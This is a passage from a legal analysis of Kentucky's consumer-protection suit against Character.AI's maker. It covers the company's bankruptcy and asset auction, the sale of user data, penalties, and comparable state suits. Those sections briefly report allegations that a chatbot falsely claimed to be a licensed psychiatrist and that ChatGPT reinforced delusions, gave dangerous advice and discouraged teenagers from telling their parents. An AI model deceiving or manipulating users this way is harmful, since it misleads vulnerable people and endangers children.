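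The $2,000 figure is also a maximum, so the judge could set a much lower rate. The US Constitution's ban on excessive fines, which the Supreme Court applied to the states in 2019, rules out a penalty grossly disproportionate to the offence. Character Technologies could point out that $100 million is hundreds of times what it probably earned from Kentucky subscribers. Coleman could answer that courts should measure the offence by the danger to children, not by subscription revenue.

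### What would the unjust enrichment count add?

Count five claims unjust enrichment. Kentucky courts generally require the plaintiff to show that it gave the defendant a benefit at its own expense, that the defendant appreciated the benefit, and that it would be unfair for the defendant to keep the benefit without paying for it.

The state's main difficulty is that users gave the company the benefit. Coleman can argue that he sues on their behalf under *parens patriae*, but a judge might decide that this doesn't make their payments the state's own. Kentucky courts also refuse to apply unjust enrichment when a contract between the parties covers the subject. A paying subscriber had a contract with the company, so the claim may work better for children who used the free service, especially if their age let them cancel the terms.

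The amount is also uncertain. The Kentucky Attorney General alleges that the defendants "reaped millions of dollars in revenues", but Character Technologies spent heavily on computing and may never have made a profit. The count is therefore unlikely to add much to what Kentucky could recover from the company. It could matter more against the founders if they made money by selling their interests.

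### Why did the company file for bankruptcy?

Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 in Delaware on 12 October 2026. The case, No. 26-11603, is before Judge Brendan Shannon. In *An Update on Character.ai*, the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and said it would wind the service down if nobody made a suitable offer to keep it running. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* cites high development costs as the cause and puts the company's debts at more than $50 million. A CNN report republished by Egypt Independent, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026), puts its assets at between $50 million and $100 million.

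Coleman's publication of the unredacted complaint five days before the bankruptcy filing probably didn't cause it. The company was evidently preparing for a sale before the chats became public. The *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* refers to a services agreement the company signed with Disney on 18 September, and Karandeep Anand, the chief executive who had overseen the 2025 safety changes, left for Disney that month. The lawsuits may still have contributed, since the company had settled five families' cases earlier in the year and faced investigations in several states.

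### Who is buying Character.AI?

Disney offered $20 million for some of the company's legal claims and a non-exclusive, perpetual licence to some of its intellectual property. Because the licence is non-exclusive, others can use the same technology, and someone else could still buy the app, the brand and the user accounts.

Disney was the "stalking horse" for the part it bid on, meaning an opening bidder that sets a minimum price and usually gets a fee if somebody outbids it. *Judge to overrule 40 states' objections to Character.ai's Disney sale rules* (Rijo, 2026) reports a fee of $700,000 and a minimum rival bid of $21.7 million. The states objected to the bidding rules, but Shannon approved them on 4 November.

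The opening bidder for the app was Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, formed in Delaware one day before Character Technologies selected it. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Character Technologies tried to keep the bidder's backer secret. Shannon approved the bidder only on condition that the backer be named. The backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

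The auction took place on 1 December. The next day, the company said in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that Smirks and Pangs had won the app with a bid worth over $32 million and that Disney had won its licence for $20 million. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash part of the app bid at $24.7 million. The rest may include debts that the buyer will take over, as its opening offer did on top of $10 million in cash. If the deal collapses, Immersive Holdings can buy the app instead.

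As of 5 December, Shannon had not approved either sale. He was due to hear objections on 7 and 8 December, and the company expected to complete both sales around the end of the month.

Kentucky has taken part in the bankruptcy alongside other states. Bot Mutiny lists it as a signatory of a 14 October notice that reserved the states' rights without objecting to a sale. Giella also counts it among the 41 states and the District of Columbia that later opposed the sale of users' data. Coleman is not known to have filed separately in the Delaware case.

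### Can Kentucky's lawsuit continue?

When a company files for bankruptcy, an automatic stay halts most lawsuits and debt collection against it. This prevents the fastest creditor from taking everything. A family suing Character Technologies for compensation would have to stop its lawsuit and bring its claim to the bankruptcy court.

An exception to bankruptcy's automatic stay, 11 U.S.C. § 362(b)(4), allows a state to start or continue a case to enforce its "police and regulatory power". The state can also enforce any resulting judgment except one for money. To decide whether the exception applies, courts ask whether the state is mainly protecting public safety and welfare, or mainly trying to improve its own finances or settle a private dispute.

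Coleman's KCPA claims should qualify, because he wants to stop practices that he says endanger children, and civil penalties are a normal way to deter them. Count five is less likely to qualify, since it seeks to recover money under a judge-made rule. The company could also argue that restitution mainly benefits particular subscribers, though courts often treat refunds as part of consumer protection when a state seeks them together with an injunction.

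The exception has practical consequences at each stage:

1. Kentucky can keep gathering evidence and take the case to trial in Frankfort.
2. If it wins, Judge Shepherd can issue an injunction, and the state can enforce it even if obeying costs the company money. In 1984 the federal appeals court that covers Delaware let Pennsylvania make a bankrupt coal company repair its mines on this basis.
3. Shepherd can also decide how much the company owes in penalties.
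4. Kentucky can't then seize the company's bank account. It has to claim the money in Delaware with the other creditors.

The company could still ask Judge Shannon for a separate order pausing the Kentucky case, arguing that the case threatens the sale or wastes money that creditors need. A New York bankruptcy judge paused states' suits against the opioid maker Purdue Pharma with such an order in 2019. Character Technologies' argument would be weaker if the sale closes on schedule, because there would be less business left to protect. It is not known whether the company has sought such an order or whether either judge has ruled on the stay.

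A company in Chapter 11 must still obey state law while it operates, so bankruptcy is no defence if the chatbots or the safety statements break the KCPA now.

### Could Kentucky collect a penalty?

Kentucky would need to file a claim in Delaware to share in whatever the company has left. Governments get at least 180 days from the start of a case like this one, so the state has until April 2027. Filing carries some risk. The Commonwealth says in its complaint that suing has not waived its sovereign immunity, which protects it from counterclaims, but a state that claims money in a bankruptcy gives up part of that immunity for disputes arising from the same events. If the Kentucky suit looked likely to last for years, Shannon could estimate the value of the claim instead of waiting for a verdict.

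How much Kentucky collects depends on its claim's rank as well as its size. Lenders with collateral are paid first, followed by the costs of the bankruptcy, certain wages and taxes, and then ordinary creditors such as suppliers. In a Chapter 7 liquidation, where the company closes, a penalty that doesn't compensate anyone for a financial loss comes after all of these, so that suppliers don't pay for the company's misconduct.

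Chapter 11 has no identical rule. In 1996 the US Supreme Court ruled that judges couldn't rank a government's penalty claim below other claims solely because it was for a penalty. But a company can propose a repayment plan that puts penalties in a separate group and pays them little, on the grounds that they would get nothing in Chapter 7. It can also move the case to Chapter 7 after selling its assets.

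In a second hypothetical, the two sales bring in $44.7 million in cash and the bankruptcy costs $8 million, which leaves $36.7 million to distribute. The company owes ordinary creditors $50 million.

| Kentucky's penalty | Rank | Kentucky would get | Other creditors would get |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Behind ordinary creditors | Nothing | 73 cents per dollar |
| $10 million | Equal to ordinary creditors | $6.1 million | 61 cents per dollar |
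| $100 million | Equal to ordinary creditors | $24.5 million | 24 cents per dollar |

The real sums could be quite different, because the example ignores any cash the company already had, debts secured by collateral, and claims by other states, and Disney may have paid part of its price in advance. But the company would need considerably more money than the auction raised before Kentucky could collect anything on a low-ranking penalty. If the penalty ranked equally with other creditors' claims, those creditors would have good reason to fight a large one.

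Restitution may be easier to collect than a penalty, because it compensates people for money they lost and so wouldn't rank as low in Chapter 7. But it is also probably the smallest amount at issue.

### Would the new owner inherit the case?

Under section 363 of the Code, a bankrupt company can sell its property "free and clear" of other people's interests in it. Buyers pay more if they don't have to worry about old lawsuits, which leaves more for creditors. The Delaware courts apply this protection broadly. In 2003 the federal appeals court that covers Delaware held that American Airlines had bought TWA's assets free of employees' discrimination claims, including claims that a federal agency was pursuing.

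Smirks and Pangs wants the same protection. *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the contract it signed on 16 November requires a court order finding that it isn't liable for "any user interactions" before the sale closes. The order also can't impose obligations the buyer hasn't agreed to. That contract predates the auction, so the final terms may differ. If Shannon grants such an order, Kentucky probably can't collect penalties from the buyer for chats in 2025.

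A sale order can clear old debts, but it can't permit the buyer to mislead parents or exploit children. Smirks and Pangs would have to obey the KCPA from its first day as owner, and Coleman could sue it over anything unlawful that it continued or was about to do. If it had read the complaint and kept the same weaknesses, it would struggle to deny that its violations were willful.

Kentucky has no injunction yet, so its position is weaker than if it had won one before the bankruptcy. An order against Character Technologies after the sale would bind a company that no longer ran anything. Courts can sometimes enforce an injunction against a successor, but the buyer would cite the free-and-clear order. The safer course would be to add the buyer to the Kentucky suit, or sue it separately, and prove what the buyer itself was doing.

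The states have also tried to get protections written into the sale. In October they set nine conditions for anyone acquiring the platform and its data. In *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, Rijo (2026) found none of the nine in the standard contract offered to bidders. The signed version added statements about consent, age checks and minors, but those were the seller's assurances to the buyer and expire when the sale closes, so they wouldn't give a parent or a state anything to enforce afterwards. Conditions in Shannon's order would be more useful, because a court could enforce them without a new trial about what the KCPA requires.

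### Can the company sell users' chats?

The Bankruptcy Code allows a company to sell personal data, but restricts the sale if the company's privacy policy included a promise not to transfer that data when it filed for bankruptcy. The sale must then either be consistent with the policy or go through an independent review, in which a court-appointed consumer privacy ombudsman advises the judge on the effects for users and possible alternatives. After the review, the judge can approve the sale if nobody has shown that it would violate other laws.

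The rule followed the collapse of Toysmart, an online toy shop majority-owned by Disney. Toysmart had promised never to share its customers' information, then offered its customer list for sale in 2000. The Federal Trade Commission sued. A Disney subsidiary paid $50,000 so that Toysmart could destroy the list and its creditors would still get some money.

The attorneys general say Character.AI promised users that it would never sell their data (Constantin, 2026, *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*). If they are right, the KCPA becomes relevant in Delaware too, because breaking that promise could be deceptive. Kentucky's new privacy law helps less, since its definition of a data sale excludes transfers made as part of a bankruptcy.

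According to *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026), an ombudsman, Lucy Thomson, was in place by 18 November. Two days later, the states asked Shannon to exclude certain sensitive data, and any models trained on it, from the sale.

The company has since made a significant concession by promising in its auction announcement that no under-18 accounts, or data associated with them, will go to Smirks and Pangs. It also disputes that the deal is a data sale, saying that adults' chats will move with the app so that those users can keep using it. That is a fair point for adults who want to continue a story. But excluding minors' data depends on knowing who is under 18, and the states say the company probably classified many minors as adults. The announcement also doesn't cover what will happen to the minors' data that stays behind.

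Excluding the accounts wouldn't remove whatever the models had learned from them. Jones points out that the company's documentation describes training its models on users' interactions. The Federal Trade Commission has dealt with this problem by making companies destroy models as well as data, including in a 2022 case over a weight-loss app for children. Destroying Character.AI's models would be a much harsher remedy than excluding accounts, since the buyer is paying for a working service. A narrower order might cover only models that the company trained on data from known children, if it can tell which models those are.

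The states' filings, as Jones describes them, show that the company told its proposed buyer it had kept records of where each model's training data came from and which consents applied. Those records could be the best available evidence for Kentucky's claims about children's data. Coleman would want an order preserving them before the company shuts its offices or hands its systems to a new owner.

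### Why do the founders matter more now?

The automatic stay protects the bankrupt company but not the people sued alongside it, so Kentucky can continue its case against Shazeer and De Freitas and collect any judgment from their own property. To collect penalties from the two men, Kentucky wouldn't have to wait for Character Technologies' lenders and suppliers to be paid.

The founders may also have far more money than the company. Garcia's complaint valued the 2024 Google deal at $2.7 billion, and the Kentucky Attorney General alleges that Shazeer was a majority shareholder. The public evidence doesn't show what either founder received, but even a small fraction of that sum would exceed everything the December auction raised. The possible size of their payout also makes count five more promising against them. Kentucky would still have to explain how much of the money came from the conduct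 it challenges, because Google was paying for technology and researchers, not just for an app with some users in Kentucky.

The founders could ask Judge Shannon to extend the stay to them. Courts occasionally agree when a suit against an executive is really a suit against the company, for example because the company has promised to cover the executive's losses. The 2019 order in the Purdue case protected the Sackler family, who owned Purdue and weren't bankrupt themselves. But such protection is usually temporary. In 2024 the US Supreme Court ruled in the same case that a Chapter 11 plan can't permanently release people who aren't bankrupt from claims unless the claimants consent. Character Technologies therefore can't use its bankruptcy to end Kentucky's case against its founders unless Kentucky agrees.

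Personal bankruptcy probably wouldn't save them either, since an individual generally can't use it to escape a government penalty.

To win any of this, Kentucky must defeat the founders' objection to jurisdiction and tie each man to unlawful conduct. If Judge Shepherd dismisses the founders, the state could still sue them in California, where they live, but it would have to persuade a court there to apply Kentucky's statute and penalties.

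## Have similar claims succeeded in other states?

New Mexico has won two consumer protection trials against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, using legal theories similar to Kentucky's. No state is known to have won such a case against a chatbot company. The table shows where the main government cases stood in early December 2026.

| Case and filing date | Legal basis | Main theory | Stage |
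|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania v. Character Technologies, May 2026 | Medical licensing law | A bot posed as a licensed psychiatrist | No ruling known |
| Florida v. OpenAI, June 2026 | Consumer law, negligence, strict liability | Deception and a dangerous product | No ruling known |
| Eight states v. OpenAI, October 2026 | Consumer laws | Deception about safety, manipulative design | No ruling known |
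| Kentucky v. Roblox, October 2025 | KCPA, negligence, failure to warn, unjust enrichment | Hidden dangers, weak safety controls | No ruling known |
| Kentucky v. TikTok, October 2024 | KCPA | Addictive design, misleading safety claims | Survived dismissal |
| Iowa v. Roblox, December 2025 | Iowa Consumer Fraud Act | Misleading claims about safety tools | Deception and some unfairness claims survived dismissal |
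| Nearly every state v. Meta, mostly 2023 | Mainly consumer laws | Addictive design, danger to children | Settled |
| New Mexico v. Meta (child safety), 2023 | Unfair Practices Act, public nuisance | Misleading safety claims, exploitation of children | State won $942 million; Meta says it will appeal |
| New Mexico v. Meta (privacy), 2021 | Unfair Practices Act | Broken privacy promises | State won $25 billion; appeal expected |

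### Suits against chatbot companies

Kentucky and Pennsylvania are the only states known to have sued Character Technologies. The 40 attorneys general who raised concerns in its bankruptcy filed a notice, not a lawsuit.

According to Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI Sued by Pennsylvania for Unlawful Medical Practice* (2026), Pennsylvania asked its Commonwealth Court to stop a Character.AI bot from practising medicine without a licence. The state isn't relying on consumer protection law. A state investigator had talked to a character described as a "doctor of psychiatry", which claimed to have gone to medical school, practised for seven years and held licences in the UK and Pennsylvania.

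Pennsylvania argues that using the title "psychiatrist" to claim authority to practise is itself a violation. On that theory, the state wouldn't have to prove that the claim misled or hurt anyone. Character.AI replied that users create the characters for entertainment and that every chat carries a disclaimer. A disclaimer is a reasonable answer to a deception claim, but a weaker answer to a law that restricts who can use a title. The company might do better to argue that a fictional psychiatrist isn't practising medicine.

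A win for Pennsylvania would help Kentucky only with its claims about characters that posed as doctors or therapists. The investigator's chat could still be useful evidence in Kentucky, because a claim to hold a particular state's licence is specific and easy to disprove.

The suits against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, are closer to Kentucky's. On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued the company in its own courts. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) explains that these are mainly consumer protection cases, not product liability cases.

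The states allege that OpenAI deceived people into thinking ChatGPT had undergone adequate safety testing. They also allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that users would trust it, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions and giving dangerous advice. Arizona further alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents, according to AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026).

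A ruling against OpenAI would help Kentucky because both companies' models generate their own replies. But two differences between the cases could affect the result. OpenAI has less opportunity than Character.AI to blame users for what its chatbot says, because users didn't write ChatGPT's basic character. OpenAI also says that nearly nine in ten teenage users use ChatGPT for learning, information, skills or productivity. If that is right, a judge would have more benefits to weigh against the harm than in a case about role-play.

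The eight states also want courts to stop OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure the models are aligned with human values. Idaho warns of "a plausible threat of civilisational collapse". Judges may doubt that a consumer protection statute allows such an order, and Kentucky asks for nothing similar.

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June. ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* reports ten counts, including violation of the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, negligence, and strict liability. Strict liability makes even a careful seller responsible for a defective product. Florida will therefore have to argue that ChatGPT is a defective product, whereas Kentucky calls Character.AI defective without bringing a product liability claim. If a Florida judge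 dismissed the strict liability count but kept the consumer protection count, Kentucky could cite the decision as evidence that the two kinds of claim are separate.

### What did New Mexico prove against Meta?

New Mexico's child safety case against Meta is the best evidence that a claim like Kentucky's can win at trial. Attorney General Raúl Torrez alleged that Meta told the public its platforms were safe for children even though their design exposed children to sexual predators and harmful content. On 24 March 2026, a jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million under the state's Unfair Practices Act.

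The jurors accepted both parts of the state's case. Fortune (2026) reported that they found Meta had made false or misleading statements and had engaged in "unconscionable" practices that took unfair advantage of children's vulnerability and inexperience. Kentucky makes much the same two allegations against Character Technologies.

New Mexico had stronger evidence than Kentucky has made public. According to JURIST's *US state court fines Meta for violating New Mexico consumer protection law* (2026), the trial evidence included repeated warnings to Meta from its own employees and outside child safety experts. No public record shows a Character Technologies employee giving managers a similar warning.

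A judge then heard the state's remaining claim, public nuisance, which covers conduct that unreasonably interferes with public health or safety. In August he ruled for the state and ordered Meta to pay an additional $567 million for treatment and prevention programmes (Moon, 2026, *Court orders Meta to pay an additional $567 million*). Kentucky hasn't brought a nuisance claim against Character Technologies, so this part of New Mexico's award isn't a guide to what Kentucky could win.

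The judge's other orders are more relevant to Kentucky. The Piñon Post's *NM judge slaps Meta with $567M child safety fund* (2026) reports that he told Meta to keep improving its age checks and to try to build, within two years, a model that better identifies children under 13. He declined to order changes to Meta's algorithms because of concerns about Section 230 and the First Amendment. If Judge Shepherd took the same approach, Kentucky would have a better chance of getting an order on age checks than one limiting how affectionate characters can be.

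New Mexico's second trial was about Facebook's promises on privacy, misinformation and hate speech. In September 2026 a different jury found that Meta had willfully misled users, and in October Judge Francis Mathew ordered it to pay $25 billion. *'No corporation is too powerful'* (Hendricks, 2026) reports Mathew's finding that Facebook kept making promises after its employees warned that it couldn't keep them. After the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consulting firm obtained millions of users' data, Facebook promised to tell people when apps misused their data, but it notified the users of only two apps out of thousands.

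This supports Kentucky's argument that a promise about future conduct can be deceptive. If Character Technologies' staff had warned that the model couldn't meet the Safety Center's "should never" standard, the company would struggle to call that standard a sincere aim.

Promises about moderation may be harder to prove deceptive. Schuettler (2026) reports in *New Mexico jury finds Facebook liable for deceiving users about privacy protections* that New Mexico failed to prove that Facebook made false claims about removing harmful content. Facebook said it removed 99% of the content that violated its standards. If Character Technologies' filters caught nearly everything, the company could similarly argue that its list of banned content was accurate. Kentucky would need to know how often the filters failed.

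Neither New Mexico result is final. A trial verdict also doesn't bind courts in other states, so Kentucky can cite these cases only as examples.

### How did jurors count 43.9 million violations?

The size of the awards depended on how many violations the jurors counted. In the child safety case, they imposed the maximum of $5,000 per violation, according to Fox Business' *Meta ordered to pay $375M after jury finds platform enabled child predators* (2026). The $375 million total therefore implies 75,000 violations. The state had wanted about $2.1 billion, or about 420,000 violations at the same rate.

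In the privacy case, the jury found 26 willful misstatements but 43.9 million violations, or about 1.7 million per misstatement. Schuettler reports that the jurors found deceptive statements had affected New Mexico's whole population of more than two million. They seem to have counted a violation for each person a statement affected.

At the maximum of $5,000 each, the violations would have cost Meta about $219.5 billion. Mathew found the maximum justified but cut the total to $25 billion, or about $570 per violation. Meta had proposed $3.45 billion. It argued that a massive fine would be unconstitutional and that the state hadn't shown that any New Mexican saw the statements, relied on them or suffered harm. An appeals court will probably have to consider those objections.

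This way of counting would greatly increase the maximum penalty on Kentucky's deception claim. If each of the seven company statements that Kentucky mainly relies on counted as one violation, the maximum would be $14,000. If a judge multiplied those statements by 5,000 Kentucky children, there would be 35,000 violations and the maximum would be $70 million. A discount as large as Mathew's would reduce that to about $8 million.

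Character Technologies could object, as Meta did, that the state hasn't shown who saw the statements. It could also cite Iowa's consumer fraud statute, under which repeating the same conduct to more than one person doesn't by itself create separate violations. Kentucky's Act has no such provision, so the company would have to persuade Judge Shepherd to reach the same result without one. Coleman would argue that the omission allows him to count violations by the number of people.

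### Which cases have only survived dismissal or settled?

Coleman's own suit against Roblox, a gaming platform popular with children, relies on the same Act, so a ruling in it would be a useful guide, but none is known. He filed the suit in the Madison Circuit Court in October 2025, accusing Roblox of assuring parents that the platform was safe while failing to warn them about predators or provide basic controls. He was still applying pressure outside court on 2 December 2026, when he urged shops to stop selling Roblox gift cards, according to West Kentucky Star's *AG continues to battle Roblox, urging retailers to pull gift cards*.

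Unlike his suit against Character Technologies, Coleman's suit against Roblox also alleges negligence and failure to warn, so the judge may have to decide whether those claims overlap with the KCPA. The alleged predators on Roblox are other users, which gives Roblox a stronger Section 230 defence than a company whose own model writes the harmful messages. A victory for Coleman on Section 230 in the Roblox case would therefore help his case against Character Technologies, but a defeat wouldn't necessarily hurt it.

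Iowa has got further with its case against Roblox. In May 2026 a judge let its deception claims and "certain unfair practice claims" proceed, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Celebrates Victory in Fight to Protect Iowa Children* (2026). The judge also refused to exempt free accounts from the consumer fraud law. He noted that Roblox makes money from users' data and said an exemption would create "a large loophole", Courthouse News reported. His reasoning supports Kentucky's argument that free use of Character.AI also counts as trade or commerce.

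Coleman's TikTok suit is at the same stage and can now proceed to discovery, in which each side must hand over evidence. Neither the Iowa ruling nor the TikTok ruling decided whether the company had done what the state alleges.

The largest sum Kentucky has obtained in this field came from a settlement with Meta. In August 2026, the company agreed to pay 47 states, the District of Columbia and several territories up to $17.1 billion over claims that its platforms were addictive and dangerous to children, according to News From The States' *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B* (2026). Kentucky's share is $358 million, according to Horsley's *Meta settles with Kentucky, other states, including changes for kids’ safety* (2026).

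That settlement shows that states can get large payments and design changes without a final ruling, at least from a company as rich as Meta. Kentucky's share alone is almost seven times the roughly $52 million that Character Technologies' auction raised. The settlement doesn't determine what "unfair" or "deceptive" means in Kentucky.

### Would a win elsewhere carry over to Kentucky?

Deception rulings should carry over to Kentucky fairly well. New Mexico's Act requires a false or misleading statement to be "knowingly made", and it covers statements connected with the sale, lease, rental or loan of goods or services. Kentucky's ban on deceptive acts doesn't mention knowledge and expressly covers services that a company only advertises or distributes. So statements that broke New Mexico's law would probably break Kentucky's too, although Kentucky would still need to prove that Character Technologies'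 own statements were misleading.

Unfairness rulings are harder to transfer because the states' statutes differ more. Besides deception, they ban the following:

| State | Unfair or unconscionable conduct | Similarity to Kentucky's wording |
|---|---|---|
| Kentucky | "Unfair" acts, meaning unconscionable ones | n/a |
| New Mexico | Unconscionable practices, including taking advantage of someone's lack of knowledge, ability, experience or capacity "to a grossly unfair degree" | Close, but with a definition that Kentucky lacks |
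| Arkansas | Any other "unconscionable, false, or deceptive" act in business | Very close |
| Kansas | Unconscionable acts, judged partly by whether the seller exploited a consumer's inability to protect their own interests | Close, but with listed factors |
| Florida | Unfair acts and, separately, unconscionable ones | Depends on which ban the court applies |
| Iowa | Acts causing substantial, unavoidable injury that benefits don't outweigh | Weak, since this is essentially the federal test |

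New Mexico's verdicts are more useful to Kentucky than a win under the federal test would be, because the jurors had to find something grossly unfair. Hendricks (2026) reports in *Potential $219 billion penalty* that jurors in the privacy case found unconscionable practices in all five categories of statement they considered. Those findings also undermine any argument that unconscionability applies only to harsh contract terms.

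But the New Mexico jurors applied a definition that refers to a person's inexperience and lack of capacity, which fits children well. Judge Shepherd could borrow that definition as a sensible reading of Kentucky's undefined term, or he could decide that Kentucky's legislators would have written it into the Act if they had wanted it.

Iowa's unfairness claims against Roblox are a weaker precedent, because a practice can be unfair under the federal test without being unconscionable. The most relevant pending suits on unconscionability are those that Arkansas and Kansas brought against OpenAI. If judges there decide whether a chatbot's design can be unconscionable, Kentucky would have rulings on nearly the same word and the same kind of product.
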